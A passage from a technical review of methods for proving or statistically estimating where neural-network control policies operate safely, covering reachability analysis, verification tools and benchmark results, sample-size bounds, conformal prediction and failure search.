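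The algorithm picks a random unclassified state and simulates the loop from there until the loop enters the goal region, leaves the permitted states or reaches an already classified region. It records which piece the loop was in at each step. A linear program then looks for a large polytope around the starting state whose states all pass through the same pieces and end in the same region. The loop is exactly linear along that route, so the polytopes contain no over-approximation.

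Take $|x| \le 0.5$ as the goal region in the running example, and suppose the algorithm picks 0.7. The loop moves to 0.6 and then 0.4, with the policy cut off at both steps. The other starts on this route have to satisfy

$$2x - 0.8 \ge 0.533 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 4x - 2.4 \le 0.5$$

This single run proves that all starting states between 0.667 and 0.725 are safe. A run from 0.9 breaks the limit at the fourth step and proves that all starting states above 0.875 and up to 0.95 are unsafe. The state 0.8 is never classified as safe or unsafe, because the loop stays there without reaching the goal or breaking the limit.

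Sadraddini and colleagues tested the algorithm on a pendulum with two state variables that could bounce off a springy wall. The maps showed faults that a single verdict would have hidden. One network had a thin strip of unsafe starting states in the middle of a large safe region. Another had a region without a verdict, where the researchers found that the pendulum kept bouncing off the wall. The linear programs took less than 0.1 seconds each on average, even for the largest network.

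The networks were tiny, though, with only one or two neurons in some layers, and they controlled the pendulum poorly. A network with $N$ ReLU neurons can have up to $2^N$ pieces, and each polytope has to fit inside one piece at every step, so larger networks need many small polytopes. The algorithm could not handle a larger network that the researchers had trained on the same task.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

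Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backwards from the safety requirement instead of following sets forwards. It assigns each state a value, which is the smallest safety margin the plant will have from then on if the controller always acts optimally. The recoverable states are those with a value of zero or more.

For a plant that moves in discrete steps, the calculation starts with the present margin $c(x)$ and repeats one update:

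$$V_0(x) = c(x), \qquad V_{k+1}(x) = \min\Big\{c(x),\ \max_{u \in \mathcal{U}} V_k(f(x,u))\Big\}$$

$V_k$ is the smallest margin over the next $k$ steps when the best actions are taken. In the running example, where $c(x) = 2 - |x|$, the states with a nonnegative value extend to 2 at first. This boundary then moves to 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125, and approaches 1, the edge of the recoverable set. To find the learned policy's own region, engineers can replace the best action with the policy's action. The boundary then moves from 2 to 1.4, 1.1 and 0.95, and approaches 0.8.

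All the intermediate boundaries are too large, so stopping this calculation early errs on the dangerous side, unlike a forward enclosure, which is conservative.

For a plant that moves continuously, Derajić gives the corresponding equation:

$$\min\Big\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \nabla V \cdot f(x,u),\ \ c(x) - V\Big\} = 0$$

Under the best action, the value either stays constant as the plant moves or equals the present margin. For Derajić's robot, which drives towards a wall, the value is the distance to the wall minus the braking distance. If the robot is 6 metres from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, where its braking distance is 10 metres, the value is −4 metres. The method can also allow for disturbances by treating them as an opponent that sees the controller's action and picks the worst response.

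Computers usually solve the equation on a grid. They store one value per grid point, estimate slopes from neighbouring points and repeat the backward update until the values stop changing. With 100 points per dimension and four bytes per value, a grid for two state variables has $10^4$ points and takes up 40 kilobytes, while a grid for six has $10^{12}$ points and takes up 4 terabytes. A computer that updates a billion points per second would need 17 minutes for one pass over the six-variable grid. With ten state variables, one pass would take about 3,000 years.

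Derajić puts the practical limit at roughly five or six state variables, where computation takes seconds to minutes. A solution is also valid only for the constraint it was computed with, so a robot that detects a new obstacle would need a new solution.

### Replacing the grid with a neural network

DeepReach, a method by Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin, replaces the table of values with a neural network that takes a state and a time and outputs a value. Training picks random states and times and penalises the network for violating the Hamilton-Jacobi equation there. Memory use then depends on the size of the network instead of the number of grid points.

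Derajić trained networks for systems with up to 13 state variables, using a penalty based on the equation and adding training values from a search. In many plants, the action enters the equations linearly and the permitted actions form a polytope, so the best action is always at one of its corners. The search tries sequences of these corner actions and records the best margin it finds.

The exact method's guarantee depends on the sign of the exact value. A fitted network can get that sign wrong wherever its error is larger than the value's magnitude. Suppose the robot is 9.5 metres from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, which gives an exact value of −0.5. A network that underestimates the braking distance by 6% outputs +0.1 and classifies the state as safe, but even with full braking the robot hits the wall at 2.2 m/s. Errors matter most at the edge of the region, where values are close to zero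 and a small error can change the sign.

If engineers knew that the error never exceeded $\varepsilon$, they could accept only states with a fitted value of at least $\varepsilon$, and the accepted set would again be an inner approximation. Training doesn't supply such a bound, because it reduces the average penalty at sampled points, and the largest error may lie between them. A bound for all states requires a verifier, which brings back the computation needed to split boxes, while random test runs can support only a statistical guarantee.

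A network's design can rule out some errors. Derajić's networks learn only the amount by which the value falls short of the present margin, and this amount can't be negative. They therefore never classify a state inside a known obstacle as safe, however large their error. They can still misclassify the robot's state at 9.5 metres, because that state is not yet a collision.

### What current tools can prove

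ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for tools that analyse control systems, with a category for neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of four tools on 12 benchmark systems. One of them, CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, mostly encloses reachable sets in polynomial zonotopes, a curved version of zonotopes. Before attempting a proof, it usually simulates random runs to look for violations. CORA proved the specification in 14 of 23 benchmark instances, disproved it in seven and left two open.

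*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) introduces a newer tool, CLIPPER, which adapts the bound propagation and branch-and-bound of network verifiers to whole trajectories. CLIPPER treats all the steps of the closed loop as one long calculation. By default, it encloses the possible states in a new box after each step. Where that is too loose, it carries bounds that are linear in the starting state through all the steps. It can also split the set of states at an intermediate step, which other verifiers of this type don't do. With 96 pieces in each case, splitting intermediate states gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set.

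The researchers tested CLIPPER on 12 instances from the 2025 competition. The table compares its results with CORA's from 2026. The times are only roughly comparable because CLIPPER analysed versions of the plants that move in discrete steps, while CORA analysed continuous motion and ran on a different computer.

| Instance | State variables | Horizon | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 6 | 5 s | Proved, 0.5 s | Proved, 3.2 s |
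| Cart on a spring, stay in range | 4 | 20 s | Proved, 0.7 s | Proved, 9.0 s |
| Cart on a spring, reach goal (sigmoid network) | 4 | 5 s | False, 0.3 s | Proved, 4.7 s |
| Cart on a spring, reach goal (tanh network) | 4 | 5 s | False, 0.1 s | Proved, 2.4 s |
| Simple car, reach goal | 4 | 10 s | Proved, 79.1 s | Proved, 8.0 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | 1 s | False, 0.2 s | Proved, 4.1 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | False, 14.6 s | Disproved, 6.8 s |
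| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 3 s | Proved, 3.5 s | Proved, 5.2 s |
| Drone, climb to a set height | 12 | 5 s | No result | Proved, 33.4 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | No result | Unknown, 95.0 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 6 s | Proved, 865.1 s | Proved, 411.6 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 6 s | Proved, 105.5 s | Proved, 2.3 s |

Akinwande and colleagues count ten of the 12 instances as solved, but only six of those results are proofs. In the four marked "False", simulations indicated that the specification doesn't hold, and the time is how long CLIPPER took to compute the reachable sets. The airplane is one of these four, so its result shows that CLIPPER can handle 12 state variables over 20 steps but doesn't establish that the airplane is safe. When the researchers ran CORA on the same discrete-step models, it solved eight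 instances, all of which CLIPPER also solved.

Three specifications that CORA proved for continuous motion are false for CLIPPER's discrete-step models. These models use Euler steps, which move the state in a straight line along its current rate of change. A cart on a frictionless spring oscillates with constant amplitude, but Euler steps of half a second increase the amplitude by 12% each time. After ten steps the amplitude has tripled, and the modeled cart misses a goal that the real cart would reach.

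The other cart instance is puzzling for the same reason. With the one-second steps listed in *Closing the Loop*, every trajectory leaves the permitted range at the third step, whatever the controller does. Five tools still reported a proof, so the tests probably used shorter steps than those listed.

The difficulty of an instance depends on more than its number of state variables. CORA proved the specification for the drone, which has 12 state variables, in 33 seconds, but failed on spacecraft docking, which has only four state variables and a linear plant. The starting set for docking covers a square 36 metres wide and a range of velocities, and the controller acts 40 times. Sasaki and colleagues report that simulated runs looked stable while the computed set "explodes over time". CORA proved another benchmark, a pole balanced on a cart, only with the starting set shrunk to 40% of its width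 in each of four dimensions, or 2.6% of its volume.

Training also affects computation time. The two networks for the obstacle task are the same size, but CORA took about 180 times as long on the one trained on single points, as is standard, as it did on the one trained on sets of states.

In CLIPPER's tests, most of the looseness came from the plant. The simple car's network has 500 neurons, but only seven could switch between zero and positive in the first pass over the computed sets. CLIPPER did not split a neuron in any of the 12 instances.

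The starting sets in these benchmarks are small compared with an operating region. The simple car starts within a square 0.05 units wide, with a range of 0.01 in both heading and speed. Covering a 10 by 10 unit square, with every heading and every speed up to 2, would take about five billion such sets. CORA takes eight seconds per set, so it would need almost 1,300 years, although larger sets might work in places. The tools are therefore more useful for confirming that a planned manoeuvre is safe than for mapping everything a policy can do.

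A map can be computed when the state has two variables, even for a policy that uses camera images. Akinwande and colleagues studied an emergency braking system whose state consists of the distance to an obstacle and the car's speed. A generative network replaces the camera and produces an image for each distance. Cai, Fan and Bak had earlier divided the states into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 undecided. Using CLIPPER and a simple argument about stopping distances, Akinwande and colleagues settled 1,116 of these, reducing the undecided share from 39% to 28%. The experiments took 120 hours on a powerful graphics processor.

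### Theoretical limits

Some of the difficulty is inherent in the problem. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) recount that Katz and colleagues showed it is NP-complete to decide whether any input within given linear limits produces an output in a given polytope after a single pass through a ReLU network. Sälzer and Lange later repaired gaps in the proof. Checking a proposed input is easy, but every known method for finding one that works, or showing that none exists, takes exponential time in the worst case. Each neuron can be on or off, so a network with 300 neurons has up to $2^{300}$, about $10^{90}$, on-off patterns.

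Over unlimited time, the problem becomes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every closed loop, whether it will ever reach a given set of states. Schilling and Zimmermann prove this by building a two-counter machine out of a closed loop. The machine runs a list of instructions that add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it, or jump to another line if it is zero. Such machines can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary one will ever stop.

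The state of the closed loop is three numbers: the current line of the program and the two counters. Each pass through the network carries out one instruction, and the plant copies the network's output into the next state. The loop reaches the line marked "stop" exactly when the program stops, so an algorithm that could always predict whether the loop reaches that line could also predict whether the program stops. The network needs only three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights, and the loop starts from a single known state.

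This means that no method works for every loop, but a proof for a particular loop may still be possible. The Lyapunov certificate for the running example is one such proof, and it covers unlimited time. Schilling and Zimmermann also show that for some plants, including those that switch between several linear modes, a search will eventually find a violation if there is one. The search may never end if the loop is safe.

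## Estimating the region by running the controller

Engineers can also learn where a policy works by running it. They choose a probability distribution over starting states and operating conditions and draw many cases from it at random. For each case, they run the closed loop for a fixed time, in a simulator or on the real plant, and record whether it met the safety requirement. The share of failures estimates the *violation probability*, the chance that a case drawn from that distribution leads to failure. The method needs no equations for the network, so it also works for policies too large for a verifier to handle.

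### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the violation probability is $\varepsilon$ or more. One run then succeeds with probability at most $1-\varepsilon$, and $N$ independent runs all succeed with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. Engineers choose a small number $\beta$ and make enough runs to bring this probability down to $\beta$:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^N \le \beta \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad N \ge \frac{\ln \beta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

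For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the right-hand side is 298.07. If 299 runs all succeed, engineers can state with 95% confidence that the violation probability is below 1%. The table gives the number of successful runs needed for other targets.

| Violation probability below | 95% confidence | 99.9% confidence | $\beta = 10^{-16}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 135 | 719 |
| 1% | 299 | 688 | 3,666 |
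| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 | 36,823 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 69,075 | 368,396 |

Increasing the confidence takes relatively few extra runs. Reducing $\beta$ from 0.05 to $10^{-16}$ multiplies the number of runs by only about 12. Ruling out rarer failures takes many more, since lowering the limit on the violation probability by a factor of ten takes ten times as many runs. The number of runs doesn't depend on the number of state variables or the size of the network, so a drone with 12 state variables needs the same 299 runs as the running example.

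Tempo, Bai and Dabbene, in *Probabilistic robustness analysis*, derived explicit minimum sample sizes for control systems. The nuclear industry uses the same arithmetic for computer simulations, and Hallee and Metzroth (2017) list the standard sample sizes of 59 and 299 runs. Tests on real robots are usually too few to support strong claims. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that, at 95% confidence, 20 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 13.9%, and 50 show that it is below 5.8%.

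If $k$ of the runs fail, engineers can still bound the violation probability by using the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer failures:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\, \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta$$

The bound is the smallest $\varepsilon$ that satisfies this. Showing that the violation probability is below 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 runs if none fail, 93 if one fails, or 124 if two fail. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies this bound to policies trained by reinforcement learning. It adds set levels of noise to the test runs and certifies a policy only if the bound is no higher than the failure rate its users will accept.

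### What the confidence refers to

The violation probability is fixed but unknown. Only the draw of test cases is random, and the 95% confidence level describes that draw. If the violation probability is 1% or more, 299 runs have at least a 95% chance of including a failure.

Suppose engineers test the region $|x| \le 0.81$ in the running example, where the true boundary is 0.8. They draw starting states uniformly from the region and make each run long enough to reveal any failure. About 1.2% of the starting states lead to failure. There is a 2.4% chance that all 299 runs succeed, in which case the engineers wrongly conclude that the violation probability is below 1%. In the region $|x| \le 0.805$, only 0.6% of starting states lead to failure, so the same conclusion would be correct even though the region contains unsafe states.

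The bound holds only for the distribution from which the test cases were drawn. If operators start the running example between 0.8 and 0.805 half the time, at least half of their runs fail, regardless of the results of a test with uniform starts. In *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, Bai, Tempo and Fu ask which distribution gives a meaningful probability when the real one is unknown, and use two worst-case criteria to argue for the uniform distribution.

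The runs must also be independent. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator. For example, fifty flights on one calm afternoon can test the controller from fifty starting states, but all in nearly the same wind.

Engineers also have to choose the policy, the region and the number of runs before testing. If a policy has a violation probability of exactly 1%, a team that keeps repeating the 299-run test has a 64% chance of getting a set with no violations within 20 attempts. Engineers can retrain the policy after a failed test, but the new policy needs a new set of runs. A bound from simulated runs applies only to the simulated plant and the length of time simulated.

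### From a failure rate to a region

The formulas so far are for testing a region proposed in advance. *Scenario optimisation* also uses the runs to determine the region. Engineers define a family of nested regions whose size is set by one number, draw test cases, and shrink the region until every sampled failure lies outside it.

For the running example, the family is $|x| < r$. Engineers draw 299 values of $|x|$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and set $r$ to the smallest value that fails. The fitted region then includes the unsafe states from 0.8 up to $r$. $r$ exceeds 0.81 only if no draw lands between 0.80 and 0.81, which has probability $0.99^{299}$, or just under 5%. The zero-failure formula therefore also applies to the fitted region. With 95% confidence, at most 1% of all draws are both inside the region and unsafe. Since about 80% of draws fall inside, that is at most about 1.25% of the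 starts in the region.

A single failure deep inside a large region would force the region to shrink drastically. Engineers can avoid this by setting a limit of $k$ failures that may stay inside, and the binomial formula above gives the resulting bound. In the example, allowing one failure raises the number of draws needed from 299 to 473 for the same 1% bound and 95% confidence.

Regions with more adjustable numbers need more data. For convex problems with $d$ adjustable numbers and $m$ samples, *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (2025) gives a bound on the average violation probability:

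$$\mathbb{E}[\text{violation probability}] \le \frac{d}{m+1}$$

With 299 samples, the bound is 1/300 for the single number $r$ and 4% for a box in six variables, which has 12 faces to place. The holdout method works however complicated the region is. Engineers fit the region to one set of samples and then test it on a fresh set with the binomial formula, as *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (2025) does for reachable sets.

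*Conformal prediction*, which also supplies thresholds for runtime alarms, leads to the same bounds by ranking runs. Each run gets a score that rises as the run comes closer to a violation and is positive if the run fails. If a new run comes from the same source as $N$ earlier ones, each of the $N+1$ runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new run scores higher than all the others with probability at most $1/(N+1)$. If all the earlier runs were safe, the new run's chance of failing has the same upper limit.

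That limit is an average over all the samples the engineers might have drawn. To make a statement about the sample they have, they need the distribution of the safe share, which is beta with parameters $N-k$ and $k+1$. Its tail is the same binomial sum as before. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, proved that split conformal prediction, the version with a separate calibration sample, reduces to scenario optimisation. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) shows that the two methods produce identical reachable sets when their parameters match.

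Runs can also show which part of the state space a policy uses, even when no safety requirement is specified. Cohen, Mansour and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Finding Safe Zones of Markov Decision Processes Policies*, look for the smallest set of states that most runs never leave. Finding it exactly is NP-hard, but their algorithm comes within a factor of about two in both the size of the set and the share of runs that leave it. On a grid of 900 cells, 250 cells contained more than 80% of a policy's runs. Choosing the most visited cells can fail badly. One simple method of this kind, when choosing 60 cells, picked a disconnected set that contained no complete run.

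### Checking a learned reachable set

Lin and Bansal use these bounds to check DeepReach, the neural substitute for the Hamilton-Jacobi grid. Its network also defines a policy, which steers towards states with higher values. To allow for errors in the learned values, they keep only the states whose value is at least a threshold $\delta$. They draw $N$ states from this set, simulate the policy from each one, count the failures and solve the binomial formula for $\varepsilon$.

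Lin and Bansal's main test system consists of three vehicles that move at constant speed and must avoid one another. It has nine state variables, too many for a grid. They used 3,684,118 simulated runs, exactly the number required for $\varepsilon = 0.001\%$ and $\beta = 10^{-16}$ when no failures are allowed. The method that allows no failures certified a set with a volume of 0.56 at that level. Accepting some failures loosened the bound to 0.026% but increased the volume by 45%, to 0.81.

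With so many runs, the confidence level hardly affects the result. One set produced 731 failures, a rate of 0.020%. The bound on its violation probability is 0.021% with 90% confidence and about 0.027% with $\beta = 10^{-16}$. A tiny $\beta$ also makes it safe to try many levels of $\delta$ and keep the best. Even with a million candidate sets, the chance that any bound is wrong is at most $10^{-10}$.

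Lin and Bansal then retrained the network on simulated outcomes so that its values matched what the policy achieves. They weighted cautious errors a thousandth as heavily as dangerous ones. The table shows the volumes they could certify with a violation probability of at most 0.01%.

| System | State variables | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three vehicles | 9 | 0.782 | 0.800 |
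| Rocket landing | 6 | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | 0 | 0.19 |

In the last case, the original network's values were too inaccurate to certify any region, although its policy worked from many states. These simulations include no disturbances, and Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

### Two recent regions that rest on samples

In *Neural-NPV Control*, Niloy, Hallmark and colleagues (2026) trained policies and Lyapunov functions for plants whose behaviour changes over time. One plant is a quadrotor with six state variables, pushed by outside forces that the policy can measure. Their region contains the states whose energy stays below a limit under every permitted force. Current verifiers don't directly support that kind of nested condition, so they tested the region instead of verifying it.

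In a million simulated runs from random starting states in the region, the quadrotor reached its target every time. By the zero-failure formula, the violation probability is below 0.0003% with 95% confidence. However, every run used the same pattern of forces over time, so the bound applies only to that pattern.

The researchers also searched the region for states that violate the Lyapunov condition, and about 1% of a million search results did. The search moves towards bad states instead of sampling states at random, so this 1% isn't the probability of a violation. The violations are consistent with the clean runs, since a policy can reach its target from a state where the energy briefly rises. But because of them, this Lyapunov function can't be used to prove that the region is safe, and the evidence for the region is the simulated runs.

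Sampling the Lyapunov condition at random states would give a weaker result than sampling whole runs, because a region where the condition fails can take up only 0.01% of the volume and still lie on the path of many trajectories. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses scenario optimisation to find certificates that satisfy their conditions everywhere except in a small region, which shrinks as the sample grows. Its guarantee for whole trajectories requires the conditions to hold in that region too.

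In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) trained networks to keep a simple car model near a planned route past three obstacles. They tested three routes with 1,000 runs each. Each run began at a random point around the nominal start, with random disturbances up to three times the design limit. All the runs reached the target safely, and they certified each controller "at 99.9% confidence".

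The 99.9% comes from conformal prediction and is the chance that a new run succeeds, averaged over all the test samples the researchers might have drawn, so the average violation probability is at most 0.1%. This 99.9% is not the confidence $1-\beta$ in the zero-failure formula. For the researchers' 1,000 clean runs, that formula gives a violation probability below 0.30% with 95% confidence, or below 0.69% with 99.9% confidence. Showing a violation probability below 0.1% with 99.9% confidence would take 6,905 clean runs per controller, or around three minutes of simulation at about 0.025 seconds per run.

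### Searching for failures

Random runs are inefficient when failures are rare. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that plain sampling needs on the order of $1/p$ runs to estimate a failure probability of $p$ to a given relative accuracy. If one run in a million fails, most teams will never see a failure through random runs.

*Falsification* uses optimisation to search for a failure. Each run gets a robustness score that measures how far it stayed from a violation, and an optimiser changes the inputs to lower the score until it becomes negative. In the running example, the score can be the smallest value of $2-|x|$ during a run. It falls from 1.5 for a start at 0.5 to 1.21 for a start at 0.79, so the optimiser moves the start outwards and soon reaches failing starts above 0.8.

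*Adaptive stress testing* (AST) looks for likely failures. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes how AST uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary to choose the disturbances at each step. The adversary earns more reward for causing a failure with probable disturbances than with improbable ones. An early application found the most likely paths to a mid-air collision for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system.

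*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests AST on a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. In the simulation, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The paper compares AST with random noise and with a method that repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous 30% of noise sequences.

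| Method | Test runs | Share with a collision | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2,000 | 0% | 26 hours |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | 5.5 hours |
| Generative model | 300 | 3% | 3.9 hours |

The times exclude 1,000 training runs for each of the two search methods, which took 9 and 13 hours. AST found far more collisions than the generative model, but they all followed a similar pattern and required noise that was much less likely. The generative model found nine collisions. In four, the truck could not have braked hard enough, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

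### Why a search does not bound what remains

The 94.6% measures how well the adversary learned to cause collisions, not how often the truck would crash in operation. The 2,000 random runs produced no collisions, so if the noise follows the assumed model, the chance of a collision in this scenario is below 0.15% with 95% confidence.

A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret. An optimiser chooses each run based on earlier ones, so the runs are not independent draws from the operating distribution, and the zero-failure formula doesn't apply. The optimiser can also settle in an area with no failures, or miss a narrow strip of failures because nearby scores don't indicate that it is there. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) selects test problems on which 55% to 90% of searches found a violation, so 10% to 45% missed a violation that existed.

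*Importance sampling* can combine a directed search with a valid bound. Engineers draw more cases from dangerous areas and give each one a weight that corrects for this. If $\mu_n$ is the operating distribution and $\mu_p$ the one they sample from, a case $\theta$ has the weight

$$w(\theta) = \frac{\mu_n(\theta)}{\mu_p(\theta)}$$

and the weighted average of the failures estimates the violation probability. Suppose one case in 10,000 fails, and all the failures lie in an area that contains 1% of normal cases. Engineers take half their draws from that area and half from the operating distribution. In 10,000 runs they can now expect about 50 failures instead of one. Each failure counts as 1/50.5, so the estimate still averages one in 10,000.

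Engineers who sampled only the suspicious area would never see failures elsewhere. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) therefore sample from a mixture, with a share $\alpha$ from the suspicious area and $1-\alpha$ from the operating distribution. No importance weight can then exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$, which lets them derive a bound for a finite number of runs.

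They tested it on a region of starting states for cruise control. The region had been computed for a car that could brake at 8 m/s², but the simulated car managed only 3 m/s², so 0.845% of the starts led to a crash. With importance sampling, the bound's error shrank roughly as $1/N$, compared with $1/\sqrt{N}$ for plain sampling. The gain was smaller for a quadrotor with 12 state variables. After a million runs, the bound was 1.38% with importance sampling and 1.43% with plain sampling, while the true value was about 1.37%. The suspicious area they had identified missed some failures, but the bound remained valid because the other draws covered the whole region.

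Importance sampling improves the bound only if the runs contain failures. If every run succeeds, Dietrich and colleagues' formula gives a bound almost three times as high as the zero-failure formula does at 95% confidence, even without the factor $1/(1-\alpha)$.

In *SCORE*, Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026) run many noisy searches for the state where the Lyapunov function rises fastest. They keep the highest result from each batch and use extreme-value statistics to estimate the highest rate of increase at any state. If the upper confidence limit on that rate is negative, they accept the region. They applied the method to a system with 500 state variables at a nominal confidence of 99.99%. This confidence level assumes that the searches have explored the relevant states thoroughly. Zanotta and colleagues acknowledge that a finite number of runs cannot establish this in general.

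## What a sampled region leaves out, compared with a proved one

A set of test runs without failures puts an upper bound on the probability of failure under the test distribution. It doesn't bound the size or shape of the set of starting states that lead to failure, or how far a failing run can stray. A proof shows that no starting state in its region leads to failure, provided that its assumptions about the plant, the sensors and the computer's arithmetic are right.

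In the running example, 1.2% of starts drawn uniformly between −0.81 and 0.81 lead to failure. The probability that 100 runs all succeed is

$$(1 - 0.0123)^{100} \approx 0.29$$

so 29% of such tests would pass a range that contains failing starts. The Lyapunov proof stops at 0.761, which excludes some safe states but includes no failing ones.

### Probability and distance

After six steps, states that started between −0.81 and 0.81 range from −1.44 to 1.44. Only 1.2% of runs start more than 0.8 from the target, but they cover 44% of that range because the loop doubles the amount by which they exceed that distance at every step. In the 29% of tests without a failure, every endpoint lies within 0.8 of the target. A reachable set drawn around those endpoints leaves out the outer 44% of the range, including some states that exceed the limit of 2 one step later.

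The Hausdorff distance measures this kind of error. It is the largest distance from any point of one set to the nearest point of the other:

$$d_H(A, B) = \max\Big\{\max_{a \in A} d(a, B),\ \max_{b \in B} d(b, A)\Big\}$$

The range up to ±0.8 and the range up to ±1.44 differ by 0.64 at each end, although the missed part has a probability of only 1.2%.

With more state variables, an improbable set can extend much further along each one. If the starts are uniform in a box, a smaller box with the same proportions that contains 1% of them spans 46% of each variable's range with six variables and 68% with twelve. The same 1% could also be a thin slab across the whole box. The 299 clean runs that bound the violation probability at 1% can't be used to tell these cases apart.

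### How many samples an accurate shape takes

Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, calculate how many random runs are needed to recover a reachable set to within a Hausdorff distance $r$. Their method uses only the point each run reaches after a time $T$. To turn a statement about probability into one about distance, they need every small neighbourhood in the reachable set to have some minimum probability, so they make three assumptions to ensure it.

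First, each point of the starting set must lie in a ball of some fixed radius that fits inside the set, which rules out spikes and sharp outward corners. Second, the plant must have a Lipschitz constant $L$, which means that the distance between two trajectories grows by a factor of at most $e^{LT}$ over time $T$. Third, the density of the test distribution must be at least a fixed fraction $\rho$ of the uniform density everywhere in the starting set.

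Now take any reachable point and the neighbourhood of radius $r$ around it. Every start within $e^{-LT}r$ of that point's own start ends up in the neighbourhood. At least a share $2^{-n}$ of this small ball of starts lies in the starting set, where $n$ is the number of state variables. If the whole starting set has the volume of a ball of radius $R$, a random run therefore ends in the neighbourhood with a probability of at least

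$$\rho \left(\frac{r}{2\,e^{LT} R}\right)^{n}$$

With enough runs, every neighbourhood contains an endpoint, so every point of the reachable set is within $r$ of one. The required number of runs grows in proportion to $(e^{LT}R/r)^n$, apart from a logarithmic term and a factor that depends on $n$.

Liu and colleagues also prove that no way of processing the endpoints can avoid this growth in the worst case. They construct two problems whose starting sets are the same ball with a small hole, placed differently in each. By time $T$ the hole has grown to a radius of slightly more than $2r$, so an estimate that is accurate to within $r$ would have to show which problem it came from. But the endpoints look alike until one of them lands where the other problem has its hole. Any method therefore fails on at least one such problem, with a probability above $\delta$, if the number of samples is

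$$N < \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{e^{LT}R}{2r}\right)^{n} \ln\frac{1}{2\delta}$$

The table evaluates this for $LT = 1$, $R/r = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$. Distances can then grow by a factor of 2.7, and the target accuracy is a tenth of the starting set's radius.

| State variables | Minimum number of samples in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 2 | 213 |
| 4 | 39,000 |
| 6 | 7.3 million |
| 8 | 1.3 billion |
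| 12 | 46 trillion |

In every row, bounding the violation probability at 1% takes 299 clean runs. The number of runs guaranteed to be enough for an accurate shape is far above the minimum. With four state variables and uniform sampling, that guaranteed number is 3.4 billion.

This lower bound is a worst case over a family of problems, so a particular system may need far fewer samples. It also assumes independent random starts, so it doesn't cover adaptive sampling, where earlier results guide the choice of later starts. *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, a follow-up from October by Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), points out that the hard problems differ only in their starting sets, and that the theorem doesn't cover a method that knows both the starting set and the dynamics. Engineers usually know the starting set because they chose it.

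Engineers still don't know where in that set the policy fails, and finding out can take many runs. Suppose the tested region is a ball and the failing starts fill a smaller ball inside it, with a tenth of its radius. With $n$ state variables, a start drawn uniformly from the region lands in the smaller ball with probability $10^{-n}$. For a 95% chance of hitting it, engineers need about 30,000 runs with four state variables and 300 million with eight.

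### Converging trajectories and robot arms

The follow-up replaces $L$ with a constant $\mu$ that is negative when trajectories converge. The factor $e^{\mu T}$ is then below 1, so fewer samples are needed as time passes. For a two-variable system that spirals inwards from a square of starting points, the number of samples needed for an accuracy of 0.03 fell from about 30,000 at the start to about 100 at $T = 2.75$. The follow-up also allows regions with corners, which raise the error moderately. With 100,000 samples, the error for a triangle with a 7.5° tip was 1.7 times that for a disc of the same area.

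A good policy pulls states together, so the sets it reaches from well inside its region should be fairly easy to sample. Sampling is harder near the edge. In the running example, gaps between states grow only beyond 0.53, so small errors grow fastest close to the boundary that engineers want to locate.

The July paper also measures how quickly the error shrinks as samples are added, using simulated robot arms with two, three and four joints. Each joint adds an angle and a speed to the state. On logarithmic scales, the error falls roughly along a straight line as the number of samples grows. A slope of $-m$ means that halving the error takes $2^{1/m}$ times as many samples. The paper compares uniform sampling with adversarial sampling, which shifts the starts so that their endpoints move away from the centre of the endpoints already found.

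| State variables | Slope, uniform | Samples to halve the error | Slope, adversarial | Samples to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.28 | 12 times as many | −0.35 | 7 times as many |
| 6 | −0.21 | 27 times as many | −0.27 | 13 times as many |
| 8 | −0.17 | 65 times as many | −0.22 | 23 times as many |

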